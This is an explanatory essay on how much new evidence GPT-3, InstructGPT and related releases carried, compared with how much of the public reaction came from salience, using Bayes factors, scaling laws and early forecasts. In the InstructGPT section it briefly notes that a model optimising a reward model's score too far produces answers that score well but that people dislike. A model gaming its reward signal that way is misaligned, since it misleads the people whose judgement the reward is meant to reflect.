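# How much new evidence the landmark AI releases from GPT-3 to o1 carried, and how much of the reaction was salience

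## How to measure what a release adds to the evidence

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. With further training it can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Between 2020 and early 2025, a handful of these systems, most of them from the American company OpenAI, changed many people's beliefs about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing and how dangerous it might become. The largest change came in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers had already published much of what those two systems demonstrated, so it is unclear how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from people noticing old evidence.

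OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began to let outside developers use it in June. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. It was a base model, trained only to predict text. In January 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to follow instructions. RLHF pushes a model towards answers that people rate higher. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, gave the public a free chat page for using a later model of the GPT-3 line, tuned in much the same way. GPT-4, a stronger model that also accepted images, followed on 14 March 2023. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek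 released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025.

The size of the reaction to a release is a poor guide to how much evidence it adds. Separating the two takes some probability theory to measure the evidence and some psychology to explain the reaction.

### Odds and Bayes factors

A person's *prior* is the probability she gives a hypothesis before an observation, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. *Odds* restate a probability as a ratio, the chance that the hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false. So 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4, and 20% is odds of one quarter. The *Bayes factor* of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then fits on one line:

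posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

An observation with a factor of 1 was equally probable either way and should move nobody. A factor below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

Someone who remains unconvinced by strong evidence has not necessarily ignored it, because the claim may have been very unlikely to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real figures. Just under 0.9% of Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year. People aged 75 or older made up 57% of those who died but only 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older multiplies the odds that he died by about ten. The probability that he died is still only about 8%, because the prior was so low. Similarly, someone who gave a bold claim about AI a 5% chance in 2020, and judged that GPT-3 multiplied the odds of it by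 4, should have moved to about 17% and remained a sceptic.

A Bayes factor also does not belong to a release in the way a parameter count does. It depends on what the observer already knew. If a hypothesis makes two observations equally probable, the one that the observer expected less gives it more support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives, and what she expected depends on everything she had seen before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* the notation makes this explicit, since each probability in the Bayes factor comes with the background knowledge attached. Write G for the news of GPT-3 and C for the news of ChatGPT. The product rule of probability gives

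BF(G and C) = BF(G) × BF(C, given G)

People tend to forget the words "given G". They make no difference when two observations are separate experiments, independent once the hypothesis is fixed, because the two factors can then be multiplied without the condition. But OpenAI made ChatGPT from a descendant of GPT-3, and someone who knew GPT-3 well could have foreseen a good part of it. The *information content* of a release is how far it should move someone who already knows everything published before it, which for ChatGPT means using the factor conditional on G.

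### Four observers of the same two releases

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader starts out 50% confident that *scaling goes far*, meaning that larger models trained on more data with more computation will keep gaining broad new abilities. A system as capable as GPT-3 had an 80% chance of appearing if scaling goes far and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so its appearance multiplies the odds that scaling goes far by 4. For a reader who already knows about GPT-3, a product like ChatGPT had a 90% chance of appearing if scaling goes far and a 75% chance if it doesn't, so its appearance multiplies the odds by 1.2.

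The *follower* reads about each release as it comes out. She goes from 50% to 80% in 2020 (odds of 4 to 1) and from 80% to 83% when ChatGPT arrives (odds of 4.8 to 1). She applies the statistician Dennis Lindley's maxim, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, that "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior".

The *newcomer* first hears of language models in early 2023. For him, ChatGPT is also the first evidence that something like GPT-3 is possible, so he is right to apply both factors at once and move from 50% to 83%.

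The *neglecter* read about GPT-3 in 2020, dismissed it, and stayed at 50%. When ChatGPT came out, she too jumped to 83%. That figure is correct, but she should have been at 80% for the preceding two and a half years.

The *double counter* had correctly reached 80% in 2020. In 2023 he tries the chat page, is as astonished as the newcomer, and multiplies his odds by 4.8, which counts the 2020 evidence a second time. His odds rise from 4:1 to 19.2:1, or 95%, when the evidence supports 83%.

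| Observer | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Factor applied in 2023 | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 80% | 83% | 1.2 | none |
| Newcomer | 50% | 83% | 4.8 | none |
| Neglecter | 50% | 83% | 4.8 | stayed at 50% from 2020 to 2022 |
| Double counter | 80% | 95% | 4.8 | counted GPT-3 twice |

Asking people in the spring of 2023 whether ChatGPT had changed their minds would not have separated the newcomer, the neglecter and the double counter. All three would have answered with an emphatic yes, since each had multiplied their odds by the same 4.8. The newcomer and the neglecter would even have reported the same probabilities before and after, and they differ only in what they had read in 2020. The double counter's higher starting point doesn't identify him either, because a newcomer who started at 80% out of an optimism about scaling unrelated to GPT-3 would also move to 95%, and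 would be justified. Telling these people apart requires knowing what each had seen, when they saw it and what they made of it at the time, which surveys rarely ask.

The particular figures are unreliable, because nobody has a statistical model that yields the probability of GPT-3 in a world where scaling soon fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when hypotheses are too vague for exact likelihoods, it may still be possible to set reasonable upper and lower bounds on their ratio, and bounds are often enough. If GPT-3's factor is between 2 and 10, and ChatGPT's, given GPT-3, is between 1 and 1.5, the follower ends between 67% and 94%. That range is wide, but ChatGPT never accounts for more than about eight percentage points of the change in her probability. Anyone who disputes this has to argue that ChatGPT contained a real surprise for people who knew the earlier work,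 and that claim can be investigated.

### What people can expect to believe later

Nobody whose beliefs are in order can expect, on average, to be more convinced next year than today. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive this from the law of total probability. List the possible observations, work out the posterior after each, weight each posterior by the probability of the observation, and add up. The total is the prior. With one observation E that may or may not occur:

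P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took fear in the accused as proof of guilt, and took a lack of fear as proof too. Fear and its absence cannot both raise the probability of guilt. By the same reasoning, anyone who worries more after an impressive new model has to worry less after a disappointing one.

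A reasonable person can often predict the direction in which she will move, though people often misread the rule as ruling this out. The follower in 2021, for example, is at 80% after GPT-3 and, on the invented numbers, gives a successor like ChatGPT an 87% chance. She rises by just under 3 points if it appears and falls by more than 18 points, to about 62%, if it doesn't. The small rise is much more likely than the large fall, so her average across the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, stays at 80%.

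Metodiev and colleagues give a purer case. Suppose someone starts out equally confident that a coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias. Five heads in a row raise her confidence that it is biased from 50% to 84%. The next toss now has about an 80% chance of being heads, which would raise her confidence to 90%, and about a 20% chance of being tails, which would lower it to 60%. After the run of heads, a tail is less likely than another head but would change her confidence about four times as much. Similarly, someone who has seen a long run of better language models should expect the next one to be better too and to change her view a little. A disappointing model should change it much more.

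A problem arises when a predictable rise in someone's confidence isn't balanced by a predictable fall. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described how this can happen in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Suppose a person is 80% confident that a future model (he called it GPT-6, years before OpenAI used the name) will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%; otherwise she would say 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because the model is far off and she struggles to imagine it, she guesses that seeing it would only bring her to 20%, and she reports 18%. Someone could use this mistake to take money from her. She would agree now to sell, for $30 and only if the scary smart model arrives, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects to value the ticket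 at $20 by then. When the model arrives, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith himself questions whether the later, frightened belief is the right one. People with a fear of flying know that they will overrate the chance of a crash once on board, and they would be foolish to adopt that estimate in advance. He calls the choice between the earlier belief and the later one a judgement call, but for AI he leans towards trusting the later one because his future self will have seen more. We can infer from the arithmetic that a large, foreseeable jump in belief involves an error, but not whether the person gave too little weight to what she knew before the release or too much to what she felt after it.

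Under the rule on expected belief, a credence should also never have more than a 1/*x* chance of growing *x*-fold. Let the credence be *p*, and let *q* be the probability that it will later be at least *x* times *p*. Those cases contribute at least *q* × *x* × *p* to the average of later beliefs, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average must equal *p*, *q* × *x* cannot exceed 1, so *q* cannot exceed 1/*x*. The limit covers reaching the higher figure at any later time, because the same calculation applies if we imagine the person freezing her belief when it first gets there.

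This limit is strict for very small probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies the limit to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, one in five million. Thorstad has since said that even this figure is too high, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate such a risk. Anyone who holds it must put the chance of ever reaching 1% at no more than one in fifty thousand. If seeing an impressive model would be enough to move her to 1%, she must have thought such a model nearly impossible, and hardly anyone who had seen the scaling trends thought that. The limit applies equally to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

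The ceiling is only suggestive when applied to 2023. Someone who put 5% on a claim about AI in 2021 and updated her beliefs correctly had at most a 10% chance of reaching 50% by April 2023, but one-in-ten events do happen. Ten thousand people making the same move don't make the case ten thousand times stronger, because they all reacted to the same few releases, and a single real surprise could have moved them all. Testing whether beliefs move too much takes a long series of surprises.

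### Salience and availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the *availability heuristic*. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place; a typical text has twice as many words with K as the third letter as words that begin with K. But it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the letters. The median estimate was that the letters appeared in first place twice as often as in third. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

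Availability is usually a decent guide to frequency, since common things are generally easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman note that an accident seems more likely for a while after a driver passes an overturned car, and that nuclear war seems more likely after a film in which a malfunction starts one. They also cite research showing that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they have recently experienced as the worst they need to plan for. This matters for AI because the same habit can produce complacency before an event and alarm after it. When an outcome has no precedent, they argue, people try to construct a story that leads to it, and if no reasonable story comes to mind they dismiss the outcome as impossible or very unlikely. For many people, a chat window that answered in fluent prose may have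 supplied what such a story about AI had lacked. Carlsmith reports something similar about himself.

In *Salience*, a review of research in psychology and economics, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) call a stimulus *salient* when it attracts attention automatically and involuntarily. They name three main causes. The first is contrast with the surroundings, which is why people find a red T among blue Ls at once, no matter how many Ls there are. The second is surprise, when a stimulus differs from what memory has led the person to expect. The third is prominence, which does not depend on the content of the stimulus and can come from heavy advertising alone. People then give salient features too much weight and the remaining features too little.

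In their model a buyer values a product as a weighted sum of its attributes, and salience inflates some weights at the expense of others. One can carry the idea over to evidence by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication of Bayes factors into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + *w*₁ log BF₁ + *w*₂ log BF₂ + …

Every weight *w* should equal 1. In 2020 the neglecter gave GPT-3 a weight of 0. The double counter eventually gave it a weight of 2, which led to his 95% (odds of 4 × 4 × 1.2 = 19.2). Applying salience to AI forecasts is an analogy. Bordalo and colleagues review evidence about shoppers, investors and people choosing between lotteries. The experiments in the 1973 paper concern quantities with a known right answer, and its remarks on unique events rest on examples. Salience may plausibly affect AI forecasts in the same way, but none of these experiments tested that.

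Two details in the review are still useful. First, true information can mislead. A salesman who accurately tells a customer that phones break, and then sells him overpriced insurance, has left him worse off. A reaction to a release can therefore be mistaken even if everything people saw in the release was real. Second, salience fades. People avoid risks after a hurricane or an earthquake and take them again as the memory recedes. Evidence does not lose its force in that way, so a belief that rises with a release and falls back within a year, when nothing has happened to contradict it, looks more like a response to salience than to evidence.

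Surprise makes salience hard to separate from information content. An observation that surprises a well-informed person is usually informative too, so the two often rise together. But a release can be more salient than informative when a person is surprised only because she had not read or absorbed earlier published work, or when publicity rather than content makes the release hard to ignore.

### Four hypotheses that people run together

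The discussion so far has considered one hypothesis, but people who said in 2023 that they had "updated on AI" could have changed their minds about any of four questions. The first is how soon powerful AI will arrive. A person's forecast of this is their *timeline*, usually given as the year by which they think it is 50% likely to have arrived. The second is whether scaling suffices, that is, whether more parameters, data and computation will produce powerful AI without major new ideas. The third is how hard AI is to align, meaning to make a capable system reliably do what its developers intend. The fourth is how society will respond, such as whether companies race, governments regulate and the public cares.

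These can change independently. In 2021, someone could think that scaling suffices and still have a long timeline, because she expected the necessary training runs to cost more than anyone would pay. Someone else could doubt that scaling suffices and still have a short timeline, because he expected the new ideas to come quickly. A release therefore has four Bayes factors, which may differ in size and direction. A chat product that a hundred companies rush to copy may contain little technical news for a specialist but be strong evidence about how companies will behave. Carlsmith remarks that in early 2023 the public's sympathy for worries about AI surprised some of the most worried people and made them slightly more hopeful, while the models were making others more afraid.

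Overall worry mixes all four, and it can rise when only the timeline has moved. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is now 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you have learned nothing about the size of the waterfall. Similarly, a person who thinks powerful AI is likely but not certain, and probably safe if it comes, should expect to grow somewhat more worried as the models improve. But with the numbers in this example, becoming certain that powerful AI is coming can raise her estimate of the risk only to 10%. If her estimate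 reaches 50%, either she has learned something surprising about how hard AI is to align or how society will handle it, or she never really believed the 10% figure.

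## GPT-3 and the scaling laws of 2020

In 2020, OpenAI published two papers on how far scaling goes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., January 2020) measured how prediction improves as models grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the January study and so tested whether the improvement would continue. All ten people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second. The two papers are the baseline for judging later releases, because anyone following the field could have read both by the summer of 2020.

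### A formula for prediction error

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty over a large sample of text held back from training. The penalty is zero when *p* is 100% and about 1.7 when *p* is 18%.

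Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and varied the amount of text and computation as well. In each case the loss fell along a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase removed the same percentage of it, provided that nothing else held the model back. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula of this kind. With enough text, and the best model size for the budget, their law for computation was

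L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. The law fitted their data over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one of the same size differed in loss by a few percent. So a company could apparently buy better prediction without inventing anything. The curve had to flatten out somewhere before zero, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, but they saw no sign of it yet. Nor was the subject entirely new, since Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early paper on scaling in 2017.

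Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude with little or no departure from the power law. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, used their fitted curve to ask what would come next:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. For that amount of computation, this curve gives a loss of 1.73 and the January formula gives 1.76. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the two papers measured loss on different text. The near match between the exponents, 0.050 and 0.048, matters more, because the exponent sets how fast the loss falls as computation increases.

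With 100 times more computation, the curve gives

L(364,000) = 2.57 × 364,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.39

That is a fifth lower, which means the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the right token would rise from about 18% to about 25%. Halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times its computation.

The fall in loss of a fifth predicted from another 100-fold increase was not much smaller than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have computed the first figure with logarithms to base 2 and the second with natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter.

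A careful reader would have treated even the predicted loss of 1.39 as optimistic, because it lies beyond the point where the scaling laws for computation and data begin to conflict. By the January paper's estimates, the best model size grows as C^0.73, so 100 times more computation calls for about 29 times more parameters, or 5 trillion. But Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that, from around 1 trillion parameters, the law for computation predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows for the amount of text the model would have read.

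### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

Developers usually got a language model to do a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means adjusting its parameters on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead used *few-shot learning*, in which they put a few worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that GPT-3 would continue and left its parameters unchanged. To translate a sentence from English to French, the model receives several English sentences with their French translations, followed by the sentence to be translated.

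Experiments with GPT-2 had hinted at something similar, but the results were poor. GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues argued that the ability to pick up a task from the prompt might grow with scale just as prediction did, and GPT-3 reached 29.9%. Larger models also gained more from the examples than smaller ones. These are some of its few-shot scores beside the best results Brown and colleagues knew of, most of them from fine-tuned systems:

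| Test | Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | answer questions about a text in conversation | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WinoGrande | work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| SuperGLUE | eight mixed language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
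| DROP | read a passage and calculate from it | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC | judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

(CoQA and DROP give partial credit for overlapping words. The other scores are percentages of correct answers, apart from SuperGLUE, which is an average over its tasks.)

The TriviaQA result is striking because the earlier system had trained on the task and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 relied on what it had retained in its parameters. At the bottom of the table, GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, however the researchers phrased the question. It was generally weak at comparing two sentences. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using questions its makers chose to fool language models. Every smaller model in the series performed at chance on it, but on the hardest round the full GPT-3 closed almost half the gap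 between chance and the best system.

Some GPT-3 scores may be slightly inflated because a bug in the filtering left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the effect was minimal on most tests and flagged those where it might be larger.

GPT-3 thus often lost to specialised systems, but it was new for one base model to be able to attempt all these tasks without a separate dataset for each. Two years later, when Google announced a larger model, PaLM, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that GPT-3 was the first to show this.

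### Why the loss curve did not predict abilities

Neither paper gives a formula for working out what a model can do from its loss. Such a formula is hard to derive because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and only a few depend on a calculation, a chain of reasoning or a fact from several pages earlier. If one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and learning that skill raises the probability a model gives the right token from 10% to 90%, its loss falls by about 0.0002, which is too little to see on a graph that runs from 2.2 to 1.7.

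Gwern argued that this was a reason to expect a lot from small improvements. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words go together, and each stage lowers the loss by less than the one before. Once it has learned the easy patterns, its remaining errors are ones like writing a character as dead in one sentence and alive ten sentences later. Gwern's argument was that a model has to learn something about the world to remove those errors. But he also wrote that this argument had not convinced him before GPT-3, because a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. The scaling laws are compatible with both the argument and these doubts.

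On most tests, GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but in arithmetic, accuracy jumped between the 13-billion-parameter model and the full one. The full model could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers, and usually three-digit ones. Loss showed no matching jump. A reader who had the loss curve and the results of the seven smaller models could have predicted GPT-3's loss closely and still failed to predict how well it did arithmetic.

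Gwern thought that GPT-3's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also gave readers no reason to expect its jokes or its mostly working programming tutorials. He knew of no quantitative prediction that such abilities would appear at this scale, and of no one who could say what a further fall in loss would bring.

### What three careful readers expected

GPT-3 surprised Gwern even though he had followed scaling closely. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and had suspected, from other companies' recent models, that the scaling curve was already starting to bend. Having seen that it wasn't, he thought developers could usefully build models with trillions of parameters. He also raised the possibility of an arms race towards systems trained with reinforcement learning and 100 times more data, including images and video. An annotation to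 that idea, dated October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes". Yet in the same essay he called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", a prediction that held up much less well than what he wrote about the technology.

He made a similar mistake in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). He expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT had frightened the companies into doing so.

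In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) tried to relate test scores to loss. He took the scores of all eight models in 11 categories of test, rescaled them so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable score as 1, and plotted them against loss. Most categories rose steadily and at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored roughly as the trend in the smaller models predicted. The main exceptions were ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling words. He suspected that the last two were narrow tasks that a model suddenly masters once it begins to grasp the trick to them. He then extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to convert loss into computation.

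He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and that a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase would more likely than not be enough. Better software and cheaper hardware could bring the cost of that larger increase down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. He thought such a model could automate tasks like customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most human work.

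In April 2022, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden checked the trends against Google's PaLM. The average score was on trend. SuperGLUE was above it, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on it, and trivia questions, pronouns and sentence completion were below it. This supports the method only modestly, because PaLM took only about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3 (based on its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens), while Finnveden had extended the trend at least a thousandfold. He also had to infer PaLM's loss, which Google had not published. Since Google claimed to have improved its methods, he thought PaLM might actually be somewhat below trend. By then DeepMind's Chinchilla study had also found that Kaplan and colleagues' recipe gave models too little data for their size.

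In August 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. Its chatbots are fun enough for people to pay for but not useful for anything very important, and people dream of assistants that will shop for them online. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, says the earlier story predicted the rise of step-by-step reasoning in text, heavier use of computation while models answer, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader marked 19 of the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as right, 9 as partly right and 7 as wrong. The share marked right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

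In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the later scenario with Kokotajlo, lists some of the story's errors. The story predicted two events too late. It put the chip controls in mid-2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived.

Kokotajlo's story shows that fifteen months before ChatGPT, someone using public evidence could describe paid chatbots as the obvious next product. This doesn't mean that any sensible reader of the GPT-3 paper should have written the same story. People remember Kokotajlo's because it did well, and no one has counted the stories from 2021 that did badly.

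### Which doubts were reasonable

Many researchers were unimpressed. In his 2022 essay, Gwern recalled a consensus at the paper's release that GPT-3 was a disappointment, a colossal expense for moderate gains on tests. He is a strong advocate of scaling, so he isn't a neutral source on how its skeptics reacted, but the complaint about moderate gains fairly described the lower half of the table.

The most common objection to further scaling was its cost. Gwern put the price of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, so 100 times more computation would have cost $500 million with no savings. At the hardware prices Finnveden assumed, it comes to about $130 million. Finnveden put OpenAI's total funding at around $2 billion and DeepMind's yearly spending at close to $1 billion, so a few companies could afford the next 100-fold increase, though it was reasonable to doubt that any of them would choose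 to pay for it. Gwern says many researchers treated the expense as a refutation of scaling, which was less reasonable because a high price affects when a model will appear but not what it could do.

The worry about data was sound. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, and Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion. After considering other sources (books, private email and the speech in online videos), he concluded that developers could probably get at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl held, perhaps at greater expense. Data could therefore plausibly limit much larger models, but it was a weak reason to expect the next model to disappoint. The Chinchilla study later strengthened the worry by finding that a model of a given size should be trained on more text, which meant that developers would reach the limit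 sooner.

The strongest objection to GPT-3 as it stood was its poor reasoning. It did badly on WiC, DROP and RACE, which all test comprehension. It was less clear whether the weakness would last. On ANLI, the smaller models showed no ability and the largest showed some, as one would expect if the ability needed scale. PaLM later made large gains on the same test, but in 2020 nobody could rule out that progress would stall at a mediocre level, so staying undecided about reasoning was about right given the evidence.

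GPT-3 had already contradicted a more sweeping claim by beating the previous best on LAMBADA by 8 points without any examples and by 18 with them. Earlier in 2020, critics quoted by Brown and colleagues had pointed to a gain of just 1.5% on LAMBADA from doubling model size, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, said in July 2020 that the hype about GPT-3 was excessive. His remark didn't have to mean that the whole result should be discounted, although people could take it that way because he had the most to gain from hype. He could object to what people were claiming for one model and still have high hopes for its successors, which OpenAI went on to build.

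### How few people had tried it

Very few people could check any of this themselves. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters. Outsiders had to apply for access to the model through an *API*, a service that lets a programmer's software send text to the model and receive the continuation. Most people who heard of GPT-3 saw only samples that someone else had chosen to post.

According to Gwern, the public took notice only after this limited access began, and the samples kept impressing people for months. The loss curve and test scores had not changed since May. Some of the new interest was therefore salience, since a funny poem attracts more attention than a power law. But the samples also contained evidence that the tests had missed, such as the programming tutorials. It was reasonable to learn from them while allowing for the failures that nobody posted.

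Using a base model well also took skill. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a badly written prompt could make it look incompetent at something it could do. Getting a model to show abilities it already has is called *elicitation*, and Gwern's rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Poor results from an afternoon with GPT-3 were therefore weaker evidence of its limits than they seemed.

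Everyone else judged language technology by the consumer products they used. Gwern complained in 2022 that people still treated old samples from free translation and captioning services as typical of what laboratories had, even though the gap between PaLM and the chatbot in an Alexa speaker was vast. People whose first strong language model was ChatGPT were probably comparing it with one of those products.

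### What GPT-3 settled and what it left open

For an informed reader, GPT-3 was most useful as evidence about whether scaling suffices. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude, though it could easily have bent and Gwern had thought it was bending. Its continuation would have been unlikely if scaling were about to fail. GPT-3 also learned tasks from its prompt far better than GPT-2 had. This made it much harder to argue that the approach had already reached its limits, though it remained possible that reasoning would need a new idea.

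The result made timelines depend partly on budgets rather than on scientific discovery alone. If loss kept falling as predicted, the next large improvement would come when somebody paid for it. That argued for earlier dates, but how much earlier depended on what models could do at a given loss, which the curve could not show. Finnveden, who had worked through the numbers carefully, still thought that a model with near-perfect scores on every test in the paper would probably not be enough to transform society.

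GPT-3 provided very little evidence about how hard AI is to align. It was no surprise that a base model often ignored what a user wanted. OpenAI found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, which is a reason to worry about people misusing it. It was more relevant to alignment that abilities such as arithmetic could appear without anyone designing them or predicting when they would appear, so developers might not know in advance what to test for.

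The early signs of how society would respond were misleading. Several months after the paper, Gwern could not name another new dense model with even as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion and predated GPT-3. He concluded that Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware to follow OpenAI but did not believe in scaling. But by the spring of 2022, several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and Google had trained PaLM, while the general public still had no easy way to talk to any of these models.

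## InstructGPT and the other results published before ChatGPT

In the first half of 2022, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind published several results that an informed reader could have absorbed well before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. Some brought out abilities that existing models already had, and others came from new or better-trained models. One of the results, InstructGPT, was ChatGPT's direct predecessor.

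### How InstructGPT learned from rankings

GPT-3 continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they tuned GPT-3 in three steps to do what the user wanted.

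The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts. The contractors had invented some of these prompts, and customers had typed others into a test page for OpenAI's models. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts and their answers.

Next they trained a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair. It gives every answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person will prefer the first answer:

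P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Reward models of this kind predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with one another (about 73%).

The last step was reinforcement learning, which needed no new human judgements. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, so a model that pursues its score too far can end up with answers that score well and that people would dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they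 had trained on demonstrations:

reward = r − β × ln(P_new / P_demo)

Here P_demo is the probability the demonstration model assigned to an answer, P_new is the probability the model assigns it now, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more probable gets a penalty of 2.3β.

This tuning lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. The researchers reduced the decline in the final version by also continuing to train the model on ordinary text, but it still scored below GPT-3 on a few tests, including DROP.

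### Better answers from the same model

When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Those customers wrote the prompts for an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

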